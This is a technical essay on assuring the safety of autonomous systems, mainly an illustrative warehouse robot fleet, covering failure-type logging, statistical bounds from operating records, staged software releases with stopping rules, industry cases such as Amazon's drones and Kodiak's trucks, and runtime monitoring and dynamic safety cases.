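A safety monitor can fail by stopping a robot for a shadow or by failing to detect a picker. Many logs would record both as "detection fault". *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies how much this missing detail matters for a monitor in an autonomous vehicle.

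Distinguishing between the two types of failure makes no difference as long as nothing fails. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, enough to reach 95% confidence, and then fails once. An assessor who knew the type of failure, and could justify a minimum rate for each type, would need about 10 trillion more correct decisions to restore that confidence. An assessor who knew only that a failure had occurred would calculate that they needed roughly a thousandth as many. If the first assessor could justify only a minimum combined rate for the two types, no amount of further operation would be enough.

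The less detailed log leads to the more optimistic answer, although most people would expect the opposite from a cautious method. This log merges the types of mistake, so the assessor cannot consider the possibility that a good monitor would almost never make this particular one. When the log records the type, the assessor can consider that possibility, and one such mistake then counts heavily against the monitor.

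No fleet will record anywhere near this many decisions, so the example is a warning about the reasoning, not a practical target. When a log doesn't give the failure types, the remedy at any scale is to repeat the calculation for every possible split and take the lowest result. For example, two unlabelled failures could be two missed pickers, two false alarms, or one of each.

### What the records have to contain

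Salako and Muhammad describe a log in which each entry records the monitor's version and configuration, the data it received, the operating conditions and its decision. Someone then determines the correct decision by a rule fixed in advance, without using the monitor's own score. An equivalent log for the warehouse would need these fields:

| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Fleet manager 5.2, congestion model from week 31 | Evidence about one version may not apply to another |
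| Configuration | Limit of 1.0 metre a second, main sensor, four robots in the aisle | Some permitted settings may have almost no record |
| Conditions | Aisle 4, one picker, dry floor, 320 kg load | A good average can hide a dangerous combination |
| Exposure | 14 minutes of driving with a picker in the aisle | A count of events needs a denominator |
| Near misses | 0.8 metres from a picker at 0.7 metres a second | Harm is too rare to count |
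| Type of failure | Sensor missed the picker | Merging types can make the result too optimistic |
| Human interventions | Picker jumped clear; supervisor pressed the stop button | People may have prevented the harm |
| Age and maintenance | Robot at 9,200 hours, brakes replaced at 6,000 | Worn parts fail more often |

Exposure is the easiest field to get wrong. If the operator adds 100 robots in a storage area that no picker enters, the fleet's rate of precursor events per robot-hour falls by a third, although the pickers are at the same risk as before. The log should therefore separate the hours that robots drive near people from the hours they spend charging, waiting or driving alone. If robots spent only a fifth of the 30,000 clean robot-hours in an aisle with a picker, only 6,000 of those hours are relevant.

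If a robot brakes and nobody is hurt, the log doesn't show whether the braking was necessary, because the braking changed what happened next. Salako and Muhammad recommend using the data recorded before such an intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and acknowledge that the reconstruction depends on a model. A picker who jumps clear of a robot also changes what happens next, so the operator should count this as a near miss unless the data clearly show that the robot would have stopped in time.

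The operator must not count hours with missing logs as hours without an event, because a network fault can both interrupt the log and cause the close approaches that should be in it. If 3% of the records are missing, the operator should find out when and where the gaps occurred before calculating an event rate.

The operator does not need to keep all the data forever. Ten readings a second from 200 robots would produce about 43 billion entries a year. The operator could store hourly totals of exposure for each aisle and setting, and keep detailed data only for the 30 seconds around each near miss or intervention. It should also keep a random sample of ordinary driving, because a detector that misses close approaches will not mark them for storage.

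### Wear, seasons and rare loads

The 3/*T* bound also assumes a constant rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this can be a fair first approximation if a simple, unchanging safety subsystem keeps the overall risk low while the learned parts evolve. The warehouse robots' scanners, brakes and speed limiters form such a subsystem. But brakes wear out, and the surroundings change even when the software stays the same.

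Each robot runs 6,000 hours a year, so the first year's records cannot show how a robot wears after 15,000 hours. If brakes start to fade at 12,000 hours, the whole fleet will reach that age at about the same time, after two years of excellent records. The operator can get an earlier warning by running a few robots harder, so that they age first, and by measuring stopping distances at every service. It can also replace every robot's brakes before they reach an age that the records do not cover.

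Nine days without incident in February are weak evidence about December, when encounters between robots and people double. The top safety claim covers 12 months, so the operator needs a separate result for the peak and has only about eight weeks to collect it. Those weeks provide about 184,000 robot-hours, which is enough to support the precursor limit if there are no more than about 11 events. But the result arrives after the peak is over, so before the first peak the operator has to rely on simulation and a lower speed limit.

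Suppose one robot-hour in 1,000 involves a tall load that can tip over. The 30,000 clean hours then include 30 with a tall load, so the upper limit on the event rate for tall loads is 3/30, or one event every ten hours. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 for tall loads alone would take 30 million robot-hours of normal operation, or 25 years. Testing tall loads deliberately, including hard braking on a worn floor, is quicker. The operator could also keep tall loads out of aisles with pickers, so that the claim about pickers no longer depends on them.

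Splitting the record in this way leaves fewer hours in each part. An operator who divides the data by aisle, season, load and age will soon have no part large enough to support a claim about reliability. The operator should therefore choose the splits from the hazard analysis, before looking at the results, and keep the rest of the data together.

### Why availability is quicker to measure

The service claim is much easier to check, because blockages are frequent. Part of the claim is that 95% of blockages last no more than 10 minutes. If the first 59 blockages all meet this limit, the operator has 95% confidence in this part, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. At 20 blockages a week, recording 59 takes three weeks. If some last longer than 10 minutes, the operator needs a larger sample, but it will have about 1,000 blockages in a year.

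The other part of the claim is that the fleet is available for at least 98% of its scheduled time. Suppose 20 stops a week halt the whole fleet for an average of five minutes each. The fleet then loses 100 minutes of a 115-hour week, or 1.4%. After four weeks and 80 stops, with typical variation in how long the stops last, the 95% upper limit on the loss is about 1.8%. A month of records is therefore enough to support the claim for ordinary stops.

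A good month provides as little evidence about rare, long outages as it does about deaths. The claim allows 120 hours of downtime a year, and ordinary stops at this rate use about 87 of them, so a single fire or network failure that closed the warehouse for three days could exceed the annual limit. An operator negotiating a service contract should therefore set one target for everyday stops, which it can check within weeks, and agree separately on who pays for a long shutdown.

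## Releasing a changed version in stages

Every calculation from operating records assumes that the system stays the same while the hours are recorded. The illustrative warehouse replaces its congestion model every week, after about 23,000 robot-hours. Even with no precursor events in those hours, the 3/*T* bound would be 0.00013 an hour, 1.3 times the limit. Monthly releases would give each version about 100,000 robot-hours, but a fleet whose precursor event rate is three-quarters of the limit needs about 450,000 to show that it complies.

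The operator therefore has to approve a new version before that version has a useful record of its own. The operator can reuse some of the older evidence and start on a scale small enough that a bad version does little harm.

### Tracing a change through the case

To find out which evidence a change affects, engineers can work through the case in five steps:

1. List everything that differs between the two versions, including training data, software libraries and hardware. Comparing the installed files is safer than relying on release notes, because a retraining job may also have updated a library that the badge-reader check uses.
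2. Mark each item of evidence that came from a changed part, and each assumption or context note that mentions one.
3. Decide whether to keep the item, repeat the test or discard it.
4. Follow the "supported by" arrows upwards from the marked items, and check at each claim whether the claims below still justify it.
5. Look for new hazards. The old case is no help here, because it has no claims about them.

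For a new congestion model, the third step might give these results:

| Evidence | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Braking tests and detection trials | Keep | The model has no influence on brakes or sensors |
| Tests that the fleet manager rejects forbidden settings | Keep, if the files that enforce the limits are identical | The model can only propose settings |
| Simulated traffic at peak load | Repeat | The new model may send robots elsewhere |
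| Prediction error on last week's traffic | Discard, and measure on newer traffic | The new model trained on last week's records |
| Precursor events counted under the old model | Keep as a record of the old model | It supports the new model only if there is reason to think the new one is no worse |

The operating record in the last row covers far more hours than any test, so the operator has good reason to want to reuse it. The operator could justify this by comparing event rates before and after the change. But if the new model enters service on 1 December and temporary staff arrive at about the same time, the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the staffing change. Alternating the old and new models from shift to shift exposes both to the same seasonal conditions.

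Even then, at the expected 1.7 precursor events a week, the operator would need about three months with each model to detect reliably that the new one had doubled the rate. For blockages, at 20 a week, just over a week with each model would be enough.

### Carrying an old record over to a new version

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out how far an old system's record can support a replacement that engineers think is better. They use conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), with these assumptions:

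- Both systems do the same job in the same surroundings.
- Each system has a fixed but unknown probability of failing on a demand (one occasion when it has to act). Demands are independent, and the tests resemble real use.
- The assessor has confidence 1 − *α* that the old system's failure probability is at most *p*.
- The assessor has confidence *c* that the new system's failure probability is no higher than the old one's.
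- The new system has passed *n* tests without a failure.

The new system could miss the target *p* because the old one missed it, which has probability *α*, or because the new one is worse, which has probability 1 − *c*. In the worst case these two doubts add up, which leaves a probability of only *c* − *α* that the new system meets the target. The least favourable prior puts this probability on a failure probability of exactly *p*. It puts the rest on a value *z*, high enough to matter but low enough to have plausibly survived *n* tests. The new system's expected failure probability is then at most:

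[(*c* − *α*) *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ + (1 − *c* + *α*) *z*(1 − *z*)ⁿ] ÷ [(*c* − *α*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ + (1 − *c* + *α*)(1 − *z*)ⁿ]

In one of the paper's examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the upper bound on the new system's probability of failing on a demand is 0.111, because the assessor's confidence is consistent with an 11% chance that the new system always fails. The bound drops to 0.005 after 10 tests without a failure and to 0.00104 after 1,000.

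After that, more tests hardly help. A new version that is no worse than the old one may be exactly as bad, so the bound cannot fall below 0.001 unless the assessor has grounds to think that the old system may contain no faults. If the assessor is 50% confident that it contains none, 10,000 tests without a failure bring the bound down to 0.000037.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the probability distribution for the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one. This is optimistic even if the new system is certainly no worse. In an example where the old system fails about once in 1,000 demands on average, the correct bound after 100,000 tests without a failure is 0.000026. Using the old distribution gives about 0.000009, a third of that.

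Doubts also accumulate over a series of updates. If the operator is 95% sure that each weekly model is no worse than the one before, its confidence that the tenth update is no worse than the original model could be as low as 50%. After twenty updates, the original model's record may provide no support for the current one.

### When a longer old record makes things worse

In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) apply the same reasoning to confidence in a limit. In their example, a company has tested a self-driving car in one city and wants to deploy it in another. It wants 95% confidence that the car causes at most one fatality per 100 million miles in the second city. Beforehand, it is 90% confident, for each city, that the car is 100 times safer than this limit. It is also 95% confident that the second city is no more dangerous for the car than the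 first. The same mathematics applies to two versions of the car in one city.

The number of fatality-free miles that the company needs in the second city depends on its record in the first. Salako and colleagues' formula gives these values:

| Fatality-free miles in the first city | Fatality-free miles needed in the second |
|---|---|
| Very few | 81 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
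| 10 billion | 112 million |

A very short or very long record in the first city raises the requirement in the second above the 75.5 million miles that a company would need if it ignored the first city. A long record does so because the stated beliefs allow for a car that is almost perfect in the first city and slightly too dangerous in the second. The better the first record, the more probable such a car becomes relative to one that is merely good in both cities. An assessor can rule it out only with evidence about how the two failure rates are linked, such as an analysis showing that the same faults would cause the failures in both cities.

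If the third row is scaled to the warehouse's precursor limit, 46,000 event-free robot-hours with the old model would reduce the requirement for the new one to about 1,700 robot-hours, or 15 robots for a week. This would make frequent releases practical, but it presupposes 90% confidence that each version has an event rate 100 times below the limit. The illustrative fleet runs at three-quarters of the limit and would have three or four events in 46,000 hours, so its operator can't use the result. A supplier that wants to release often should first build in a much wider safety margin.

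### Reasons to think a retrained model is no worse

All of this depends on confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, which has to come from outside the mathematics. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that 50% confidence would be cautious when programmers fix a known fault, because they succeed more often than they make things worse. They suggest much higher confidence when an independent safety monitor is added to an unchanged system, since the monitor can stop some failures and should cause few new ones. Salako and colleagues add another source of confidence, tests in conditions deliberately harder than real use.

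Retraining fits none of these descriptions well, because it neither repairs a known fault nor leaves the old model unchanged. The operator could look at past releases instead. If engineers had compared 52 weekly models with their predecessors and found none worse, they could say with 95% confidence that at most about 6% of such models are worse. This would justify a *c* of roughly 94%, provided that the comparison measured something relevant to safety and that the retraining procedure stays the same.

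The supplier should keep a fixed set of difficult situations, never use them for training, and require the new model to do at least as well as the old one on each. Comparing average accuracy is not enough, because a model trained on a quiet month may predict ordinary traffic better but traffic during a fire drill worse.

Better still, the safety argument can already assume that every aisle holds the maximum permitted number of robots. The operator then needs confidence only in the unchanged program that enforces that maximum.

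### Expanding service as safe operation accumulates

Once a version runs safely on a small scale, the operator has to decide how quickly to expand. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much longer a fleet can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds a chosen level, and calls this amount of operation the confidence horizon.

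Their method starts from a prior probability *P* that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. It assumes that the system and its use stay the same, that mishaps on different trips are independent, and that none has happened so far. A faulty system has an unknown probability *q* of a mishap on each trip. After *T* clean trips, the probability that the next *kT* trips are also clean is:

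[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^((1 + *k*)*T*)] ÷ [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*T*]

The method uses whichever *q* makes this lowest. A high *q* would probably have led to a mishap already, and a low *q* would add little risk, so the worst value is in between. With *P* = 0.92, a record without mishaps supports 95% confidence that five times as much further operation will also be free of them. A fleet of constant size that has run for two months without a mishap can therefore run for another ten months with that confidence.

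A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. If vehicles join at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. The horizon is five times the past operation, so the fleet reaches it when total operation is 6 times its current level, at √6, or about 2.45, times the elapsed time. One clean year therefore supports about another year and a half, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size.

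Bishop and colleagues give the example of five vehicles that run for 24 months in a restricted site such as a mine. Those 120 vehicle-months of experience support another 600 vehicle-months of operation, enough for the same five vehicles to run for ten years. If ten more vehicles join every month, that period drops to about 10 months. If only three a month join in the first year, it never drops below 15.4 months. The operator can therefore choose a growth rate that keeps the risk within its limit.

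Learned driving software on public roads is unlikely to be free of faults, so for its earliest tests Bishop and colleagues replace *P* with 80% confidence that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres. This supports 90% confidence that the software will run without an accident for three times its past operation. One vehicle could run for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. Those 13 vehicle-months would support another 39, enough for the nine vehicles to run for 4.3 months. The threefold figure is an approximation that holds for roughly the first 100 vehicle-months.

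In the warehouse, the mishap would have to be something that a fault-free version never causes, such as a robot exceeding the speed limit in force. Precursor events would not qualify, because a few happen every month even when the software works correctly. If the supplier could justify *P* = 0.92, a week without a mishap with 10 robots would support a week with 50, and a week without a mishap with 50 would support full operation for about ten days.

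The method has two serious limits. A single mishap destroys the confidence, because it proves that the system has a fault. Confidence in a new version must also be built up from zero, unless the operator can show that it is no worse than the old one. Bishop and colleagues had not yet worked out how to combine their method with the results on improvement.

### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, argues in *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) that this approach exposes other road users to undue risk. He objects to justifying expansion by mishap-free testing alone, and to arguments that start from a system that is "probably perfect". He makes the same criticism of phased releases of software updates.

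The mathematics supports his view of the first stage. There is no confidence horizon without past operation, and a prior of 0.92 leaves up to an 8% chance of a mishap as soon as the vehicles start. People near the vehicles are exposed to this risk so that the developer can find out whether its prior was right.

A small first stage limits the total harm, because a few vehicles can't cover many miles and the developer stops them after the first serious event. But the risk per mile may still be too high. Suppose a truck developer accepts a 5% chance of a fatal crash in each stage. Ordinary trucks, at 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, reach a 5% chance after about 3 million miles. If the developer's stage covers only 100,000 miles, it has accepted a risk per mile about 30 times as high. The developer therefore needs to limit the risk per mile as well as the total risk of a stage, and a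 few weeks without a serious event can't show that the risk per mile is within its limit.

Koopman proposes building confidence on the safety case instead of on vehicle testing. In the warehouse, the safety manager would approve a stage only when every claim about it has support, and would then use the stage to look for wrong assumptions. Hours without incident would be required for expanding, but would never justify it alone. This answers most of the objection, though some risk remains in any first use. A warehouse can reduce that risk in ways that aren't possible on a road, for example by running the first shifts with no pickers on the floor.

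### Shadow running and a trial on ten robots

In shadow running, the new version receives live data and makes its decisions, but the old version stays in control. A week of this tests the new congestion model on 23,000 robot-hours of real traffic without exposing anyone to its mistakes. Engineers can compare its predictions with what happened and count how often it proposes a setting outside the permitted range. If the fleet manager makes 600 decisions an hour and the two versions differ on 2% of them, there will be about 1,400 differences in a week. Engineers could examine every difference in aisles with pickers and a random sample of the others.

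Shadow running can't show what happens when robots follow the new routes, because the old model still decides where they go. For example, if the new model routes 30 robots into the same corner, the robots don't follow those routes. The next step is therefore a small trial.

If the new version directs 10 robots for a week, it accumulates about 1,150 robot-hours. If no precursor event occurs in that time, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such events is 3/1,150, or 0.0026 per robot-hour. This is 26 times the permitted rate, so the trial can rule out only gross faults.

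The trial does limit the harm from such a fault. At 26 times the permitted rate, the 10 robots would cause about three precursor events in the week, while all 200 robots would cause about 60. At one death per 200,000 events, those 60 events would use up half the annual allowance for deaths.

The other 190 robots still follow the old model during the trial, so it cannot reveal problems that appear only when the whole fleet follows the new one. Running both models can also create a problem that neither has alone, because two controllers now share the aisles. A trial on a few robots suits an update to the robots' own software, but for an update to the fleet manager it is better to switch over one aisle at a time, or the whole floor for one quiet shift.

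### Stopping rules and rollback

The operator should decide before the release which results will stop it, because once it is under way and orders are late, people find reasons why an event didn't count. Some events should stop the release at once, such as contact with a person, a robot blocking an escape route or a speed above the limit in force. Precursor events need a numerical limit instead, because some will occur even with a good version.

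The table shows a possible rule and the chance that it stops a release. The ordinary version has the fleet's expected rate, which is three-quarters of the limit.

| One-week stage | Stop after this many precursor events | Ordinary version | Twice the limit | Ten times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 robots | 2 | 0.4% | 2% | 32% |
| 50 robots | 3 | 1% | 11% | 93% |
| 200 robots | 6 | 0.9% | 31% | Almost 100% |

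The rule rarely stops a good version and almost always stops a very bad one by the second or third stage, but a version at twice the permitted rate will probably pass all three. The operator has to rely on continued monitoring to find such a version, and on the rest of the assurance case to make one unlikely.

The whole sequence takes four weeks, including a week of shadow running at the start. A warehouse that trains a model every week can therefore release about one in four of its models. Running several releases at once would save time, but if events increased, nobody could tell which version was the cause.

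Stopping a release is useful only if the operator can return to the old version. The old software has to stay installed and approved, and it has to be able to read the data that the new version has written. Rolling back is also a change in service, with the same transition hazard as any other. It is safest when all robots are stopped clear of the escape routes. The operator should practise and time the rollback before the release. If it takes 20 minutes, the robots' own protective functions have to keep people safe for at least that long.

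The old version may also be out of date. If the operator has moved the packing stations since it was last used, its record comes from a different floor layout. In that case, the better fallback is a simple fixed configuration with every robot moving at 0.5 metres a second.

### Amazon's drone crashes

In December 2024 two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other at the company's test site in Oregon. According to US National Transportation Safety Board records, they were flying in light rain. Faulty readings from their lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) caused the software to register a landing and cut power to the motors while the drones were around 60 metres up. A recent software update had made the lidar more prone to such errors.

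Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Amazon's previous drone model had switches on its landing gear that confirmed contact with the ground, and that the MK30 did not. Amazon disputed that removing them had caused the crashes. Even if Amazon is right, the removal affects the safety case. The claim that the motors stop only on the ground would have had two independent supports on the older drone. Without the switches, the claim depended much more on the lidar, so an update to the lidar software called for new evidence, including tests in rain. Engineers who assessed the switch removal and the software update separately could have judged both acceptable.

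The crashes happened at a test site and hurt nobody, which is a good argument for testing an update away from the public first. They also support a strict stopping rule, under which one aircraft falling for an unknown reason means that every other aircraft with the same software should land as soon as it safely can. Amazon paused its drone deliveries in January 2025 and resumed them in the spring with updated software.

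### Aurora's routes and trucks

Aurora started its driverless freight service in spring 2025 on one route, between Dallas and Houston, by day and in good weather. It added night driving that summer, and later the route to El Paso. A new route leaves the truck unchanged, so braking and sensor tests still apply, but engineers have to redo the analysis of junctions, weather, roadworks and places to stop.

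Aurora changed the hardware, the software and the truck platform together in its second-generation trucks of July 2026. Few of the old tests apply to the new trucks, and if the crash rate rose, it would be hard to identify the cause. Running them first on the Dallas–Houston route, where Aurora has the longest record, would at least keep the surroundings constant.

### Kodiak's move to the highway

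Kodiak began driverless operation in December 2024 on industrial roads in the Permian Basin, an oil region of Texas and New Mexico, where its trucks work for Atlas Energy Solutions. By the end of September 2026, 37 customer trucks had done about 58,000 hours of paid, low-speed driverless work, according to *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

The next step is a 219-mile highway route between Dallas and Houston. Kodiak AI (2026) uses the same driving system there as in the Permian Basin but writes a separate safety case for each operating environment, with the highway case building on the earlier one. This division is sensible because evidence about stopping distances or merging traffic does not apply to both environments, although evidence about how the computer handles a failed sensor may.

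The 58,000 hours can't support the highway claim through the "no worse" argument. Littlewood and colleagues note that their result also applies to one system in two environments, if the new environment is no more demanding than the old. As a warning, they cite the guidance unit of the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane 5, mistakenly believing that the new rocket would be no more demanding. A highway at full speed is more demanding for a truck than a slow industrial road.

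Kodiak also has evidence from the highway. Its trucks have driven more than 3.5 million autonomous miles between Dallas and Houston since 2019, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). But safety drivers aboard could prevent crashes, and the system changed over those seven years. Daily preparation runs with the planned driverless hardware and software began only in August 2026. At one run a day, four months would add up to about 26,000 miles, far too few to show a low crash rate. Kodiak also tests without a driver on closed tracks, where it can stage situations that are too rare or dangerous for a public road.

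In late September, Kodiak's trucks still had an observer in the cab, although the company said they were completing deliveries without the observer taking control. The driverless highway service had not begun by the start of December. *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) describes the company as close to its highway debut. 中财网 reports that Kodiak plans to start by the end of the year with freight for IKEA, but only once the highway safety case is complete.

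## Checking the case during operation

A staged release will probably miss a version that causes precursor events at twice the permitted rate. Conditions also change after a release, for instance when the floor wears or a new shift pattern puts more pickers in an aisle. The operator therefore has to keep checking whether the claims in the assurance case are still true.

### An indicator for each claim

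Every important claim and assumption needs a safety performance indicator, the measurement with a threshold that UL 4600 calls for. Each indicator also needs an owner with the authority to act and a response chosen beforehand, because a breach that belongs to nobody can stay on a dashboard for weeks. The illustrative warehouse might start with these:

| Claim or assumption | Threshold | Owner | First response |
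|---|---|---|---|
| At most one precursor event per 10,000 robot-hours | Seven or more events in a week | Safety manager | Limit robots near pickers to 0.5 metres a second |
| The fleet manager applies only permitted settings | One setting outside the range | Safety manager | Switch to a fixed configuration and freeze adaptation |
| A robot meets a person 0.5 times an hour on average | More than 0.6 in any shift | Shift supervisor | Send fewer robots into aisles with pickers |
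| Loaded robots brake at 1.5 metres per second squared | Average below 1.4 over 100 stops in an aisle | Maintenance manager | Slow the robots there and inspect the floor |
| No load exceeds 500 kg | One heavier load | Stock manager | Unload the shelf and weigh similar ones |
| Robots always have a valid speed limit | Three robots in an hour stop for lack of one | Network manager | Close the affected area to robots |
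| No picker receives more than 240 items an hour | One hour above 240 | Operations manager | Slow deliveries to that picker |

Alarm thresholds should come from the argument and leave time to act before a claim fails. With the original 3-metre sensor, for example, a robot moving at 1.0 metre per second needs 0.96 + 1.9/*a* metres to stop before it meets a picker walking towards it, where *a* is the braking rate in metres per second squared. This distance reaches 3 metres when *a* falls to about 0.93. An alarm at 1.4 gives the maintenance manager plenty of warning, but one at 0.95 would be too late because some robots brake worse than the average.

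### Measuring the fleet and testing the case

Most of the figures a warehouse already collects, such as parcels per hour, availability and the number of close approaches, measure performance, and they can all look good even when the assurance case is wrong.

For example, the warehouse case assumes that at most 1 in 100 close approaches leads to contact. Suppose the operator records 90 close approaches in a year, well below the permitted 120, but five of them end in contact. If the assumption were true, the chance of five or more contacts would be only about 1 in 400. The assumed link between close approaches and deaths probably doesn't hold, and the operator can no longer rely on the low count.

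Disagreements between sensors also test the case. If the badge readers show an empty aisle but a robot detects a person there, the software has recorded an occupied aisle as empty. The evidence for Claim 4 (that the current settings are permitted and their conditions hold) was therefore false, even if the robot slowed down correctly and nobody was hurt.

Not every claim can be tested during operation. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which deals with robots that work beside people, distinguishes three properties: whether engineers can monitor a claim, whether they can assess the result, and whether they can update the case. A claim about the number of pickers in an aisle has all three. The claim that the hazard list is complete is much harder to monitor because no sensor measures which hazards the analysts missed. The nearest substitute is to count incidents that match no listed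 hazard, with a threshold of one.

### Setting the alarm for precursor events

At the permitted rate, the fleet averages 2.3 precursor events in a week of 23,000 robot-hours. If the events are independent, the probability of exactly *k* in a week is e^(−2.3) × 2.3^*k* / *k*!. The probability of seven or more is therefore 0.0094, so an alarm set at that threshold would sound falsely about once every two years. If the rate tripled to 6.9 a week, the alarm would sound in any given week with probability about 0.53, and at least once in three weeks with probability 0.90.

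| Alarm at | False alarms if the fleet is exactly at its limit | Probability of detecting a tripled rate in a given week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 events | 10 a year | 0.91 |
| 5 events | 4 a year | 0.82 |
| 6 events | 3 in two years | 0.69 |
| 7 events | 1 in two years | 0.53 |
| 8 events | 1 in seven years | 0.39 |

A lower threshold detects trouble sooner but causes more false alarms. If every alarm slows the robots for two days, a threshold of five means about nine days of slow running a year, compared with one day for a threshold of seven. A wide safety margin also allows a more sensitive alarm, because false alarms are rarer when the fleet is well inside its limit. The illustrative fleet expects 1.7 events a week, and at that rate a threshold of five would cause only three false alarms in two years.

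The weekly alarm is poor at detecting smaller increases. If the rate doubled, a weekly alarm set at seven would have only a 55% chance of sounding within four weeks. A second alarm on each four-week total, set at 16, would have a 74% chance and would give a false alarm about once every three years. The operator should use both, because the weekly alarm reacts faster to a sudden failure.

### When nothing is reported

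A week without events is normal and should happen about 18% of the time at the expected rate. Three such weeks in a row should happen by chance only about once in four years, so they deserve an investigation too. The robots may have become safer, but a dirty camera or a failed upload would produce the same result.

A partial recording failure is harder to notice. If the rate triples while half the events go unrecorded, the operator sees an average of 3.45 a week, which looks like an ordinary bad month. The chance that the weekly alarm sounds drops from 0.53 to 0.06.

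The staged close approaches with a dummy, described earlier, guard against this if the operator repeats them each week in a different aisle. In a week with missing data, the count can still raise an alarm, but it can't show that the limit was met.

### Monitoring the assumptions

Each assumption in the case has its own way of failing unnoticed.

Badge readers miss visitors without badges and count two pickers who enter on one badge as one person. The operator can compare the readers' counts with the number of people the robots detect and look into any aisle where the two often differ. Averages can also hide a crowded aisle. Ten aisles with two pickers each have the same average as one aisle with eleven and nine with one, but the supplier is unlikely to have simulated an aisle with eleven pickers.

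Robots can measure the floor's grip while they work, using the braking at each ordinary stop as a test. They can also weigh a shelf as they lift it, if somebody checks the lifting sensor against a known weight.

For the network, the longest gap between messages matters more than the average loss rate. Suppose the fleet manager sends each robot its limit five times a second and one message in 1,000 goes missing. A robot will almost never miss five in a row if the losses are independent, but if they all come from a dead spot behind a steel rack, every robot that drives there will stop.

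### Detecting drift

Drift is a gradual change that no single reading reveals. A control chart, a standard tool of factory quality control, detects it by averaging many readings. Suppose deceleration in individual stops averages 1.5 metres per second squared, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The average of 100 stops then has a standard deviation of 0.015. A fall of three times that amount in the average, to about 1.45, is very unlikely to be chance, so the maintenance manager gets a warning before the average reaches the threshold of 1.4.

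Other methods compare whole distributions, such as this month's spread of pickers across the aisles and the spread assumed in the simulations. Others track a model's prediction error. This is a weak measure for the congestion model because the model is retrained every week. Each new version learns the latest traffic pattern and keeps predicting well, even if the warehouse has moved far from the conditions assumed in the case.

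Monitoring should compare new data with the data on which the safety manager approved the case, not with last week's data. If the number of people in an aisle rises by 2% a week, no weekly comparison will look alarming, but the number will almost triple in a year.

### Runtime verification

Some claims are precise enough for software to check continuously. In runtime verification, engineers write a property in a formal language, and a monitor checks whether the running system satisfies it. Unlike a model checker, the monitor examines only what happens during operation, so it works on systems too large to check exhaustively. It also doesn't need access to the robot's software, which helps an operator whose supplier won't disclose it.

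*Runtime Verification of the ARIAC competition*, by Ferrando, Kootbally and colleagues, applied this to a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The contest took place in a simulated warehouse, where a gantry robot, hung from an overhead frame, collected items and placed them on trays. Contestants scored points for correct items, accurate placement and speed. The 2020 contest did not monitor the robot's distance from people, so a contestant could get the highest score even if the robot hit a simulated worker.

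The researchers took a minimum distance from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share space with people:

*d* = *v*ₕ(*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *v*ᵣ*t*₁ + *B* + *δ*

*v*ₕ and *v*ᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot, *t*₁ is the time to detect the person and signal a stop, *t*₂ is the time the robot then needs to stop, *B* is its braking distance and *δ* is an extra allowance. The researchers set *t*₁ to 1 second, *t*₂ to 1.5 seconds, *B* to zero and *δ* to 2.6 metres. With a person walking at 1.4 metres a second and a robot moving at 1.0, the minimum distance is 3.5 + 1.0 + 2.6 = 7.1 metres.

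The simulator published both positions and speeds 100 times a second, and the monitor checked each snapshot. When a sample control program was about to drive the robot into a worker, the monitor detected the violation and logged an error but did not stop the robot.

The study shows that a monitor can expose behaviour that a performance score misses, but moving it to a real warehouse would take more work. The simulator provides everyone's exact position, while a real monitor would depend on sensors that can miss people. The zero braking distance also needs justification, since a robot that takes 1.5 seconds to stop would normally travel some distance in that time. And a parked robot would violate the rule whenever somebody stood within 2.6 metres of it, which happens all day at a picking station. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) still lists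 the transfer from this contest to industrial use as an open problem.

Other monitors have run on physical machines. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues describe a robot arm for catching space debris that had 20 formal requirements. Its monitors detected injected faults, but some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation ran into hardware limits during the tests. *Runtime Verification of Timed Properties in Autonomous Robots* checked timing requirements on a Robotnik robot, using software that could both record violations and react to them.

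A monitor can itself contain mistakes. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) reduces this risk with a monitor that has been proved correct by computer. The monitor assigns a risk level to each situation and selects the matching action. In the case study, it ran on seven chosen situations, including a robot moving too fast, one pressing too hard and an emergency. The proof covers only the step from input to action, so a wrong position reading or a badly chosen limit would still lead to the wrong action.

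### Dynamic safety cases

A monitor's alarm is more useful if engineers can see which claims depend on it. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes keeping the safety case connected to the system throughout its life, so that engineers can act before an accident. The proposed cycle has four activities: identify the weak points in the argument, monitor data about them, analyse what the data mean for confidence in the claims, and respond by changing the system or the case. The paper's example is from aviation.

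Later work applies the idea to systems built from parts. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* combines dynamic cases with modular ones, so that software can reassess a case when the system reconfigures itself. In a warehouse, this could limit the reassessment to the robot type that changed.

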